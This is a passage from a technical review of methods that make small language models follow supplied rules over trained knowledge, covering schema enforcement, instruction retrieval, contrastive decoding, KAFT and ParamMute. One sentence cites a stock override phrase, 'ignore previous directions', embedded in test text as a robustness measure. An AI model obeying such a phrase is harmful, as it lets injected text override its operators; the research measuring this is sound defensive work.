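| Chavan | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14 mixed tasks | 77.1 | 98.6 |
| Ray | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Calendar entries | 91.5 | 48.0 |
| Ray | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Short puzzles | 39.0 | 23.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | SmolLM3, 3 billion | Competition mathematics | 55.5 | 44.6 |

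In Chavan's tests, enforcing the schema made every record valid and turned the receipt's prices into proper numbers. It didn't restore the missing email, because the schema accepted output with only one action. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced both actions under the constraint, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", and it still got full marks.

Ray's puzzles required reasoning before the answer, and a schema that allows only the answer leaves no room for it. This may explain the losses on puzzles and mathematics, but not those on calendar entries, where the request stated the length of the meeting. Of the 104 calendar failures under the constraint, 102 had only the length wrong. A schema that listed the permitted lengths could have ruled out an answer of 180 minutes, but not an answer of 60 instead of 30.

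Enforcement also makes errors harder to detect. Across Ray's three smallest models, it raised the share of valid records on the puzzles from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that were both valid and correct hardly changed, going from 12.0% to 11.0%. A program would therefore accept and act on nearly all the records it would previously have rejected.

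Studies disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it lowers scores more. Lee and colleagues attribute an average loss of 3.9 points to the request and 1.6 to enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the request had little effect, while enforcement lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 points and another's by 25.3. Because an average doesn't show how much a particular model will lose, a builder should test the chosen model with a free-form answer, a requested format and an enforced one.

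Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and applying the format constraint afterwards. In a small trial with four models, this produced usable correct answers 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a schema that held only the answer. A schema with a field for reasoning before the answer reached 36.5% and needs only one pass.

### Fine-tuning on the format

Fine-tuning can improve the content of a record as well as its structure. In *STAGE* (2026), enforcing the schema on a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned on the task raised the share of valid records by three points but lowered the accuracy of their values by two. Fine-tuning it raised the accuracy of the values by 22 points and the share of fully correct records by 36.

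Adding enforcement to the trained model lowered validity by four points, which correct masking shouldn't do. The drop may be due to schemas that the software couldn't process. A builder with a well-trained model should therefore check whether enforcement helps.

The training data also teach the model how often to use the format. Santillana fine-tuned the smaller security model on data in which almost every reply was a tool call. The model's success rate on requests that needed a call rose from 42.8% to 54.8%, but it then called a tool on 70 of 72 requests that didn't need one. The share of plainly unrelated questions it answered without a call fell from 35% to zero. Likewise, a clinic that trains its assistant only on questions with a matching rule should expect it to cite a rule for every question, even when none applies.

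### Retrieving instructions for a frozen model

A builder can supply procedures in the same way as facts, without changing the model's weights. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran had a large model, GPT-5, write one instruction for each small group of similar training questions. The instructions average 280 words, and each contains background knowledge, a procedure and common mistakes. For each new question, software retrieves the five closest instructions and puts them in the small model's prompt.

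For suspected toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the bowel, the background knowledge is that a plain X-ray confirms the diagnosis. The procedure is to order the X-ray first, then a CT scan if doubt remains. The common mistakes include ordering the CT scan first.

Five models in the 2-to-4-billion-parameter class averaged 64.3% on medical licensing questions with no added text, 68.1% with textbook passages and 74.9% with the retrieved instructions. Random instructions lowered the average to 62.3%, so the gain depended on the content of the instructions. The gains were smaller in law, from 50.9% to 54.2%, and in mathematics, from 84.1% to 86.5%. In mathematics, taking the majority answer from three attempts scored slightly higher, at 87.4%.

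To find out which part helped with which errors, the team asked each question five times. They inferred that a model lacked a fact if it was wrong every time, and that it was switching between options if it was sometimes right. They counted a question as repaired if three new attempts were all correct, then subtracted the share of questions repaired by new attempts without any help.

Background knowledge alone corrected the answers to 20% of the medical questions that models always got wrong. Thinking or majority voting corrected less than 7% of such questions in any subject. Supplying procedures and common mistakes helped only with questions that a model sometimes got right. In law, common mistakes corrected 19% of the questions that models rarely got right, compared with 14% for background knowledge. Before deciding what to write, a builder can check whether the model ever gets a question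 right, since a better procedure is unlikely to help if it never does.

A large model that writes text for a small one could pass on the answers, as the tutoring agent's teacher sometimes did. Alkiek and colleagues tested this by hiding the medical question and showing only the answer options and the retrieved text. The small models chose the right option 38.4% of the time with instructions and 39.8% with textbook passages, compared with 22.7% with the options alone. The instructions therefore gave away about as much as the textbook passages did.

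The team argues that a hospital could respond to a changed guideline by editing one instruction. Higher accuracy doesn't establish this, because the team didn't alter any instructions to see whether the answers changed accordingly. The best evidence that the models used the background knowledge is that, with it, they correctly answered questions they had never got right without it.

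## Prompting and decoding against the prior

A good instruction can supply a fact that a model lacks, but it may not stop the model from giving an answer that its training made likely. A developer can counter this tendency without retraining the model by changing the prompt or the software that picks each token. Changing the prompt is easier, so it makes sense to try that first.

### One extra sentence

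*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the simplest remedies on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The answers to its tasks are easy to work out from the prompt, but the model leans towards numbers and words that are common in ordinary text.

In the counting task, the model has to count a row of identical letters. It did well on multiples of ten and scored 0% on most other lengths. In the acronym task, it joins the first letters of a list of words, so "Counter Affairs Trigram" gives "CAT". In the cipher task, it moves every letter of a coded word back by a fixed number of places. With a shift of one, "jogjefm" becomes "infidel". The model worked out all seven letters correctly but then wrote "infield".

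Zhang and colleagues then added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the end of the prompt. The table shows the effect on accuracy, along with the results of fine-tuning.

| Task | Original prompt (%) | Extra sentence (%) | Whole model fine-tuned (%) | Best single layer fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 72.3 |
| Acronyms | 12.8 | 46.3 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| Shift cipher | 31.9 | 34.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |

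The extra sentence gives no information about any answer, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it was getting wrong. The sentence barely helped with the cipher, though, which would have been hard to predict from the tasks. Where it helped most, the model still got about half the questions wrong.

### Finding the prior inside the network

The fine-tuning came from an attempt to find where in the network the prior takes effect. Llama 3 passes each token through 32 layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, and a final step converts the last list into token scores. A technique called the logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer's numbers, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

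To measure the prior, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to guess the answer to a cipher puzzle before it had seen the coded word. They used the scores from this blind guess to rank the first tokens of seven-letter words, then compared that ranking with the ranking at each layer when the model was given the real puzzle. Most layers correlated significantly with the prior either on nearly every question or on none. With a set as large as 10,000 words, even a weak correlation is statistically significant, so the results show which layers reflect the prior but not which ones cause the mistakes.

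The team fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They used 2,000 to 8,000 examples per task and kept every test answer out of the training data, so a model tested on a row of 43 letters had not been trained on any example whose answer was 43. Tuning one early layer worked better than tuning the whole model, especially for counting, where the whole model apparently overfitted. The single-layer figures are for the best layer the team found, so they slightly overstate how well tuning one layer works.

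After tuning, the model no longer favoured multiples of ten, and its accuracy fell as the rows got longer, as one would expect if it were counting. Tuning helped less with three-digit multiplication, where no answer is common enough for the model to prefer it. This suggests that much of the gain came from weakening the prior. Some of it probably came from practice, since multiplication improved too.

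The team tried two ways of using the model's internal numbers without fine-tuning it, and neither worked. They trained probes, small separate networks, to read the answer from those numbers, but the probes' accuracy fell to 0% on answers that weren't in their training data. They also pushed the numbers in a direction that earlier research had linked to following the context, but the model then scored 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms, both below its original scores.

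### Redefining a familiar word

A clinic may also need a model to use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense, such as "urgent" for anything due within two weeks. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez studied this with the word "toxic" in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026). They asked nine models to label comments from five datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity. One definition covered any disruptive behaviour in a game, while others required an attack on a protected group.

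The first prompt only named the task. Later ones added the dataset's definition, four labelled examples, or both, and the team also tried software that optimises prompts automatically. They measured how often a better prompt corrected a mistake:

rescue rate = P(correct with the better prompt | wrong with the first prompt)

Overall, models corrected 34.8% of their mistakes. With only two possible labels, this means they repeated the same wrong answer almost two-thirds of the time. When a model had reported more than 90% confidence in its wrong answer, the correction rate was 20.8%. Some of these "mistakes" may be right answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the human labels, and no prompt should change those. But rates also stayed below 50% on a dataset designed to reduce one known bias in such labels.

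Larger models did not consistently respond better. The rescue rate fell from 37.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 31.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Among the Mistral models, it rose from 31.6% at 7 billion parameters to 44.2% at 24 billion.

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from the wrong datasets. Narrow definitions of hate speech made the models underapply the label by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definitions made them overapply it by 9 to 13 points. The models' average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91%. A clinic therefore can't rely on the model's confidence to detect an outdated definition.

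The team suggests choosing a model whose own definition of the concept is close to the dataset's. They asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and used embeddings to compare the explanation with the dataset's definition. After they allowed for differences between datasets, closer matches went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.41). This is good advice for a fixed labelling task but risky for a hybrid system. If a clinic defines "urgent" as two weeks, a model that already uses that meaning will score well without using the clinic's definition, and may go on using two weeks when the clinic changes it to one.

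### Asking a model to know less

A prompt can also ask the model to play someone who knows less, such as a simulated pupil. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who had answered 750 reading questions on 156 texts. They split the pupils into two groups and used one as the standard. That group averaged 0.687, and the other averaged 0.661.

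Six models were each told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly". GPT-5.4 scored 0.974, and the other five scored between 0.956 and 0.985. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the real pupils' than any of the six models did.

Balog and Bakken then limited what the model could see. The model read the text and wrote down at most four facts. Software then removed the text, and the model answered from its notes. Balog and Bakken took the limit of four from research on human working memory and did not tune it to the pupils' scores. In another version, the model saw the question first and noted at most two relevant facts. The table shows the gap between the simulated and real average scores.

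| Model | Role-play prompt only | Two facts chosen for the question | Four facts from one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.279 | 0.238 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.129 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.285 | 0.238 | 0.031 |

Taking notes without knowing the question closed most of the gap for Llama and Gemini Flash-Lite, but only about half of it for GPT-5.4. Seeing the question first made the limit largely ineffective, presumably because two well-chosen facts often contain the answer.

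A model can get a realistic average score without finding the same questions hard as real pupils do. For Llama with four facts, success rates on individual questions correlated with the pupils' at 0.301. Random guessing reached 0.409, probably because questions with more options are harder for everyone, and the two groups of real pupils correlated with each other at 0.895. Yuan and colleagues argue that a simulated student's mistakes should follow from its stated limits and recur on similar problems, which is a much stricter test than matching an average.

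Deleting facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the four most important, so the improvement seems to come mostly from losing information rather than from reading as a child would. The models also kept their adult vocabulary and their skill at eliminating wrong options, because both are in the weights.

Simulated pupils also depart from their assigned profiles in conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) analysed 130 practice sessions between teachers and simulated children, all chosen because the child had departed from its profile at least once. The child used knowledge or methods beyond its profile in 67% of these departures in a subtraction exercise, 55% in a science exercise and 37% in an addition exercise. In another 8% to 12%, the child noticed its own misconception or learned from the teacher when it was supposed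 to do neither.

Xu and colleagues then repeated questions that had led GPT-5.3-chat to reveal too much. In the subtraction exercise, it did so again 62% of the time when given the question alone, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given the preceding conversation. Newer models generally did better, although the test put GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage because it used only questions that model had already failed. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 departed from the profile slightly less often on single questions but more often in conversation.

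### Withholding text from the model

Balog and Bakken's method worked as well as it did because software removed the text. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) demonstrates this more clearly, using facts that no model could have learned in training. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a game character who doesn't know the language. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The prompt contains the whole scene, including a list of the languages the character knows, but many models still have the character mention the mirror.

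Every scene has a twin with a different object and place, which makes it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

Across 11 open models of up to 40 billion parameters, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When asked directly, most of the models could correctly say what the character understood. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive lowered net use by about 20 points, but it made characters 9 points less likely to use information they were allowed to have.

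Asking the model to list what the character can perceive before answering worked better, with an average reduction of 65%. But the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 listed the hidden fact in 53% of cases where the character couldn't understand the speech, and GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 91%. In a second set of scenes, software replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Average net use fell from 61 points to zero, and characters used permitted information as often as before.

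Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion. The small model may make less use of everything in its prompt, so its lower net use isn't necessarily an advantage. When Zhang changed only how the scene's data was arranged in the prompt, net use for one 31-billion-parameter model went from 0 to 62 points, so a test with a single layout can be badly misleading.

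If the clinic's assistant serves both patients and staff, its software should leave staff-only rules out of the patients' prompts, because an instruction to keep them secret may fail. The software can't leave out the textbook answer of three days of antibiotics, because the model learned it in training and stores it in its weights. To reduce that answer's influence, the builder has to change how the software chooses tokens.

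### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed running the model twice for each token, once with the supplied text and once without it. The first run gives p(y | c, x), the probability of token y given the text c and the question x. The second gives p(y | x), which represents the model's prior. Both runs also include the part of the answer written so far. The effect of the text on a token is the difference between the logarithms:

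effect of the text = log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x)

This is positive for tokens that the text makes more likely. Context-aware decoding multiplies the effect by a chosen strength a and adds it to the original log-probability:

log p′(y) = (1 + a) log p(y | c, x) − a log p(y | x) + constant

Taking exponentials gives

p′(y) ∝ p(y | c, x)^(1+a) / p(y | x)^a

and the software rescales the results so that they add up to one. With a = 0, this is ordinary decoding.

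Suppose the clinic's assistant has to choose between the textbook's "3" and rule 12's "5", and the builder sets a = 1. The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | With the rule | Without the rule | Weight (first squared, divided by second) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (textbook) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.3125 | 0.09 |
| 5 (rule 12) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.91 |

The last column covers only these two answers. With the rule, "3" was still slightly more likely than "5", but the rule had made "5" eight times as likely as it was without it, and the formula amplifies that change. In this example, any strength above about 0.09 puts "5" ahead.

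The method can only strengthen an effect that already exists. If the rule leaves the probabilities unchanged, the two runs agree and the formula returns the original distribution. The method can also promote an implausible token. The number 12 appears in the prompt as the rule's label, so "12" might have a probability of 0.01 with the rule and 0.00001 without it. Its weight would be 10, and the assistant would prescribe twelve days. Software can prevent this by considering only tokens that are reasonably likely in the first run.

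Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages with swapped-in answers, like those of Longpre and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 19.1% to 41.2% for a GPT-Neo model with about 3 billion parameters, and from 9.6% to 37.7% for a LLaMA model with 30 billion. Neither model was instruction-tuned. An instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 model with 3 billion parameters improved only from 71.4% to 73.3%, and lost 1.5 points on the unaltered passages. In the one family tested across many sizes, larger models gained more from the method, which fits the earlier evidence that larger models of that period relied more on stored facts.

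### Leaving out the instruction instead

Prior-aware decoding, described in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024), uses the same formula as context-aware decoding, but makes the model rely more on an instruction instead of a document. It does this by leaving the instruction out of the second run. Suppose the instruction is to write the alphabet without the letter D, and the output so far is "A B C". The second run receives only "A B C", so it gives "D" a high probability, and the software subtracts that prediction.

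Douglas and colleagues derive the formula from an assumption about how the model combines two tendencies. Let p_C be the distribution that follows the instruction, p_L the one that continues the familiar pattern, and p_M the model's actual output. If

p_M ∝ p_C^g × p_L^(1−g)

then solving for p_C gives

p_C ∝ p_M^(1+a) / p_L^a, where a = (1 − g)/g

If the instruction and the pattern have equal weight, g is 0.5 and the correct strength is 1. If the instruction has only a third of the weight, the correct strength is 2. A builder doesn't know g, and too high a strength overcorrects, so they have to find a good value by testing.

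With a strength of 2, the method improved results in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 47.8% to 66.9% on changing a familiar sequence, and from 55.7% to 87.2% on questions that gave a word or symbol a new meaning. The method also helped with stray commands. Mistral's success rate at repeating a text that contained "ignore previous directions" rose from 60.5% to 77.8%. However, all eleven models are now old, and the tasks were easy to split into an instruction and a remainder. A clinic's prompt may be harder to split.

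### Separating the passage from the instruction

Context-aware decoding changes the passage and the instruction together, because removing a passage normally means rewriting the instruction that refers to it. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured the two effects separately in six recent models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They either swapped the passage for an unrelated one or replaced the instruction to use the passage with its opposite. Changing the passage typically lowered the log-probability of the model's answer 22 times as much as changing the instruction.

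The instruction still matters when passage and memory disagree. In those cases, reversing it changed the odds between the two answers by at least a factor of four in every model. It had much less effect when they agreed, so strengthening the instruction should do little harm to answers that are already correct. The team therefore gave each contrast its own strength:

score = ℓ + g_D(ℓ − ℓ_D) + g_E(ℓ − ℓ_E)

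Here ℓ is the log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ_D is the log-probability with the opposite instruction, and ℓ_E is the log-probability with the unrelated passage. The researchers set g_D to 1 and g_E to 0.5. The table gives average scores out of 100 for agreement with the passage's answer.

| Method | Runs per token | Passage contradicts memory | Ordinary passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
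| Context-aware decoding | 2 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Unrelated passage only | 2 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Opposite instruction only | 2 | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Both, with separate strengths | 3 | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Context-aware decoding did best on contradictions, but on ordinary passages it turned 7.1% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. The version with three runs did this to 3.7%. Contrasting only the instruction looks like a good compromise for a small system, because it needs two runs and did not hurt average performance on ordinary passages.

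A second run roughly doubles the computation for each token, although its prompt is shorter if it leaves out a long passage. The extra computation hardly matters when the output is a rule number and a dose. For a long treatment plan, it offsets part of the saving that led the builder to choose a small model. The software also needs the model's scores for each token, which a local model provides but many hosted services don't.

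### When the supplied text is wrong

These methods make an answer depend more on the supplied text, whether or not the text is right. Suppose retrieval returns the clinic's rule for kidney infections, which specifies seven days. With this rule, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.2. Without it, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.02. Ordinary decoding would usually not produce "7", but context-aware decoding with a = 1 gives it a probability of 0.82.

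*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) shows that context-aware decoding can replace a right answer with a wrong one even when the passage is correct. Asked who took over the role of Dumbledore, a model answered "Michael Gambon" both without a passage and with one that named him. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor in the role. "Gambon" was probably already so likely that the passage could hardly raise its probability, so a small shift towards another name could decide the result.

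Their remedy is a gate that chooses between the two runs at each token. If the distributions are similar and the model is confident without the text, the gate uses the run without it. Otherwise it uses the run with the text if that one is confident, and a contrastive formula if not. The formula decided 1% to 2% of tokens. On questions chosen to separate helpful from unhelpful passages, adding the gate to context-aware decoding raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 28 points. The gate helped much less against misleading passages in a small sample without that selection, where accuracy was 50% with no text, 29% with the text and 31% with the gate.

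The gate suits a general assistant, but in a hybrid system it would make bypass part of the design, because it lets the model answer from its weights whenever the model is confident and the text makes little difference. A clinic could still use the gate's comparison of probabilities with and without the text. If the probabilities hardly change when software removes rule 12, the assistant probably didn't need the rule to produce its answer, and the clinic can flag that question for a test with an altered rule.

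## Fine-tuning a model to rely on supplied information

Prompting and decoding don't change a model's weights, so the software has to counter the same prior on every question. Fine-tuning can change the weights, but the obvious training set of questions, supporting texts and correct answers can strengthen the prior.

### Why ordinary examples can strengthen the prior

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes its assistant on past questions, each with its rule and the correct answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is −log p(answer | rule, question). Reading the rule can't reduce the loss by more than the loss the model would have without it:

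largest possible saving = −log p(answer | question)

In the decoding example, the model with no rule gave the textbook's "3" a probability of 0.8 and "5" a probability of 0.05. If the rule specifies three days, reading it can reduce the loss by at most 0.22. If the rule specifies five, reading it can reduce the loss by 3.0, about 13 times as much. Most of the clinic's rules probably agree with the textbook, so most of its examples would do little to teach the model to read the rules. The model can remove the small loss on those examples just as well by assigning the textbook's answers a higher probability.

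During instruction tuning, a model's reliance on the supplied text first rises and then falls. Goyal, Baek and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and named it context-parametric inversion. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which summarises their explanation, the training updates mostly reinforce stored knowledge when the model already knows a large share of the training answers.

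Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related problem in eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each model to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most of the models made more errors after their developers' instruction tuning than before it. Errors fell again when the team removed the chat template (the markers that show whether text comes from the user or the assistant), which shows that the models still had the ability. With the template in place, they gave less weight to the user's text.

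Whether an example teaches a model to use supplied text depends on the model, since one model may know an answer that another has to look up. Wang and colleagues therefore used a small fine-tuned model to score each training example by how strongly its response attended to the user's text. In three popular instruction-tuning datasets, only 10% to 23% of examples passed their threshold. They added a special token to those examples during training and to every question at test time. This raised a 1.1-billion-parameter model's score on questions about a passage by 1.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the dataset. The gain is small, but the method needs no new data. It can have side effects. One 7-billion-parameter model found 70% of the hidden material, up from 34%, but its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

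### Knowledge-aware fine-tuning

A more direct remedy is to write examples that the model can't answer from memory. Li and colleagues, who measured how often T5 and PaLM models ignored altered passages, proposed this in 2022 as knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT. It trains a model to use its sources in a fixed order of priority:

relevant text > stored knowledge > irrelevant text

A text counts as relevant only if an answer follows from it. A passage can be on the right topic, or contain the answer's words, without being relevant.

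One of their training questions asks in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. The passage describes a meeting in Hungary on 25 February 1991. To get a false but plausible answer, the team gave a T5 model a prompt that began "Let's play a game of writing fake answers", followed by examples such as "Somalia" for the country the United States fought in the First World War. T5 answered "Russia". Software discarded fake answers that were too long or too close to the real one, then replaced "Hungary" with "Russia" throughout the passage.

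The table applies KAFT's four types of context to this question. The last column adapts the targets to a system that must answer only from its knowledge base.

| Text in the prompt | KAFT's target answer | Target for a closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | Hungary (from context) | Hungary |
| Altered passage | Russia (from context) | Russia |
| Irrelevant passage | The model's own closed-book answer (irrelevant context) | Nothing found |
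| No passage | The model's own closed-book answer (empty context) | Nothing found |

In the bottom two rows, KAFT uses the model's closed-book answer even when that answer is wrong. Requiring the correct answer there would reward memorizing, as it did in the early T5 experiments. A builder therefore has to prepare new training data for each model, because each has its own closed-book answers. In a hybrid system, those two rows would also train the model to bypass the knowledge base whenever retrieval fails, so the last column replaces them.

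After fine-tuning with KAFT, the largest PaLM model followed an altered passage 24 times as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and it avoided taking an answer from an irrelevant passage six times as often. Training on altered passages produced most of the first improvement and training on irrelevant ones most of the second, so a builder needs both kinds in the training data.

Clean data helps even without altered passages, as the earlier comparison of fine-tuning data for PaLM and T5 showed. A clinic with little time should therefore first check that every rule in its training set supports the answer paired with it.

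Training a medical assistant on altered rules exposes it to false doses, which it might remember. Li and colleagues checked for this by asking their models the training questions again without the passage. The larger T5 model's answers matched the invented ones 6.8% of the time, up from 6.6% before training. For the 3-billion-parameter T5, the rate rose from 6.1% to 7.2%. The models had mostly learned to follow the passage rather than memorize the false facts, but a clinic should repeat the check on its own doses.

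### Muting the layers that store facts

KAFT changes how a model uses its stored knowledge. ParamMute, which Huang and colleagues tested on natural conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, also shuts off part of the network that supplies that knowledge.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's list of numbers separately. If x is that list, the feed-forward network computes

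FFN(x) = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j = σ(k_j · x)

Here k_j is a key, v_j is a value, and σ is a function that leaves strong matches large and makes weak ones small or negative. When x matches a key, the network adds a large amount of the corresponding value to its output. In an idealised case, one key would match text about the capital of France, and its value would raise the score of "Paris". Facts are rarely stored this neatly, but earlier research supports the general idea that feed-forward networks work like a memory and hold much of a model's knowledge.

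Huang and colleagues measured the share of keys with a positive a_j in each layer while a model gave an answer. They compared answers that contradicted the passage with answers that agreed with it:

activation gap = average share for contradicting answers − average share for agreeing answers

The gap was close to zero in most layers. It was largest between about 60% and 85% of the way through the network, in models with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The contradicting and agreeing answers belong to different questions, so the gap alone doesn't show that those layers cause override. The team therefore multiplied each a_j in the chosen layers by a suppression coefficient λ between 0 and 1. As λ fell, the contradicting answers became less likely, which is better evidence that these layers cause override. The effect on agreeing answers is unclear, since the paper reports in one place that they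 became more likely and in another that they became slightly less likely.

The full method sets λ to 0 in the eight layers with the largest gaps, then fine-tunes the model on 32,580 questions with passages. Half of the training loss is the ordinary kind. The other half is a margin loss:

margin loss = max(0, γ − [log p(y | c, q) − log p(y | q)])

where q is the question, c the passage and y the correct answer. The part in square brackets is the effect of the text, the same quantity that context-aware decoding amplifies. The model pays a penalty until this effect reaches the margin γ, which rises from 1 to 5 during training.

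At γ = 5, the model avoids the penalty only if the passage makes the answer about 148 times as likely as it was without the passage. Since no probability can exceed 1, the answer's probability without the passage must be below 0.7%. An assistant that gives "3" a probability of 80% with no rule would have to reduce it to below 0.7%. The margin loss therefore penalizes bypass directly, even when the rule and the textbook agree, whereas the ordinary loss does not depend on where a correct answer comes from.

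The next table compares methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The figures are averages over six datasets of natural conflicts and three of invented ones. Context recall is the share of answers that match the passage, and memory recall is the share that match the stored answer.

| Method | Natural: context recall (%) | Natural: memory recall (%) | Invented: context recall (%) | Invented: memory recall (%) |
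|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.4 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Prompt presenting the passage as someone's opinion | 55.6 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 14.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | 62.8 | 10.3 | 60.7 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 9.7 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 |

The prompt attributed the passage to a man named Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". All the fine-tuning methods did better than prompting and decoding, with only small differences among them. KAFT followed invented passages slightly more often than ParamMute did.

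Ordinary fine-tuning did well here because the team made sure the passages contained the answers. Some of its advantage also came from teaching the model to answer in the short form used for scoring. In a related test with extra passages mixed in, fine-tuning raised the share of exactly matching answers on one dataset from 12% to 64%, while context recall rose only from 57% to 69%.

Muting and training each achieve most of the effect alone. On natural conflicts, muting without training gave a context recall of 68.6% and a memory recall of 6.3%, and training without muting gave 69.5% and 7.0%. Muting randomly chosen layers and then training gave 67.7% and 7.2%, so choosing the layers carefully adds about two points of context recall. A builder who can't easily alter the network's layers would lose little by training alone.

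### Results below 4 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues also applied ParamMute to smaller models. These are the results on the natural conflicts, with two larger models for comparison.

| Model | Context recall before (%) | Context recall after (%) | Memory recall before (%) | Memory recall after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 43.6 | 56.2 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 35.4 | 49.8 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
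| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 54.5 | 61.8 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 53.1 | 65.0 | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 58.6 | 64.4 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62.8 | 65.8 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 62.1 | 68.1 | 15.3 | 6.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger Qwen models answered from memory more often than the smaller ones. Afterwards, models of every size did so about 6% of the time, and they differed mainly in how many answers matched neither the passage nor the model's memory: about 37% for the smallest Qwen model and 26% for the largest. A very small model's remaining errors are therefore mostly failures to read the passage correctly, and further work on its prior wouldn't fix them.

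After fine-tuning, the model still answers some questions from memory. In a sample of 50 errors made by the 8-billion-parameter model, 11 were answers from memory, typically dates, counts and names. When the team asked each of those 11 questions five more times, the model gave the same wrong answer every time for eight of them. Doses and durations are facts of the same kind, so a clinic should test them separately.

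### Training a model to copy

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a model to reuse the wording of the supplied text. They had compared six models' answers to 839 questions and noticed that the models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. Six models are too few to show that copying caused this, but training a model to copy is an easy way to test the idea.

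They measure copying in two ways. If an answer has |A| tokens and contains copied fragments of lengths |f|, then

coverage = Σ |f| / |A| and density = Σ |f|² / |A|

Density distinguishes quotation from shared vocabulary. A ten-token answer that copies one run of six tokens and another of two has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of 4. If the eight copied tokens were isolated matches, coverage would still be 0.8, but density would be only 0.8.

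To build the training set, a model writes six answers to each question, three ordinary and three that copy heavily from the supplied text. Of the copying answers, one only rearranges sentences from the text, another adds short links between them, and the third is repeatedly criticized and revised until it copies enough. Software discards answers that are unfaithful, irrelevant or hard to read, and a language model ranks the rest in a tournament. Where the correct answer is known, the software appends it to the best copying answer and adds wrong answers to the other copying ones, so that the model being trained also learns to reach the right conclusion.

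The final step is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Each question yields about five pairs. Training the resulting model, CopyPasteLLM, took only 365 questions, compared with 32,580 for ParamMute.

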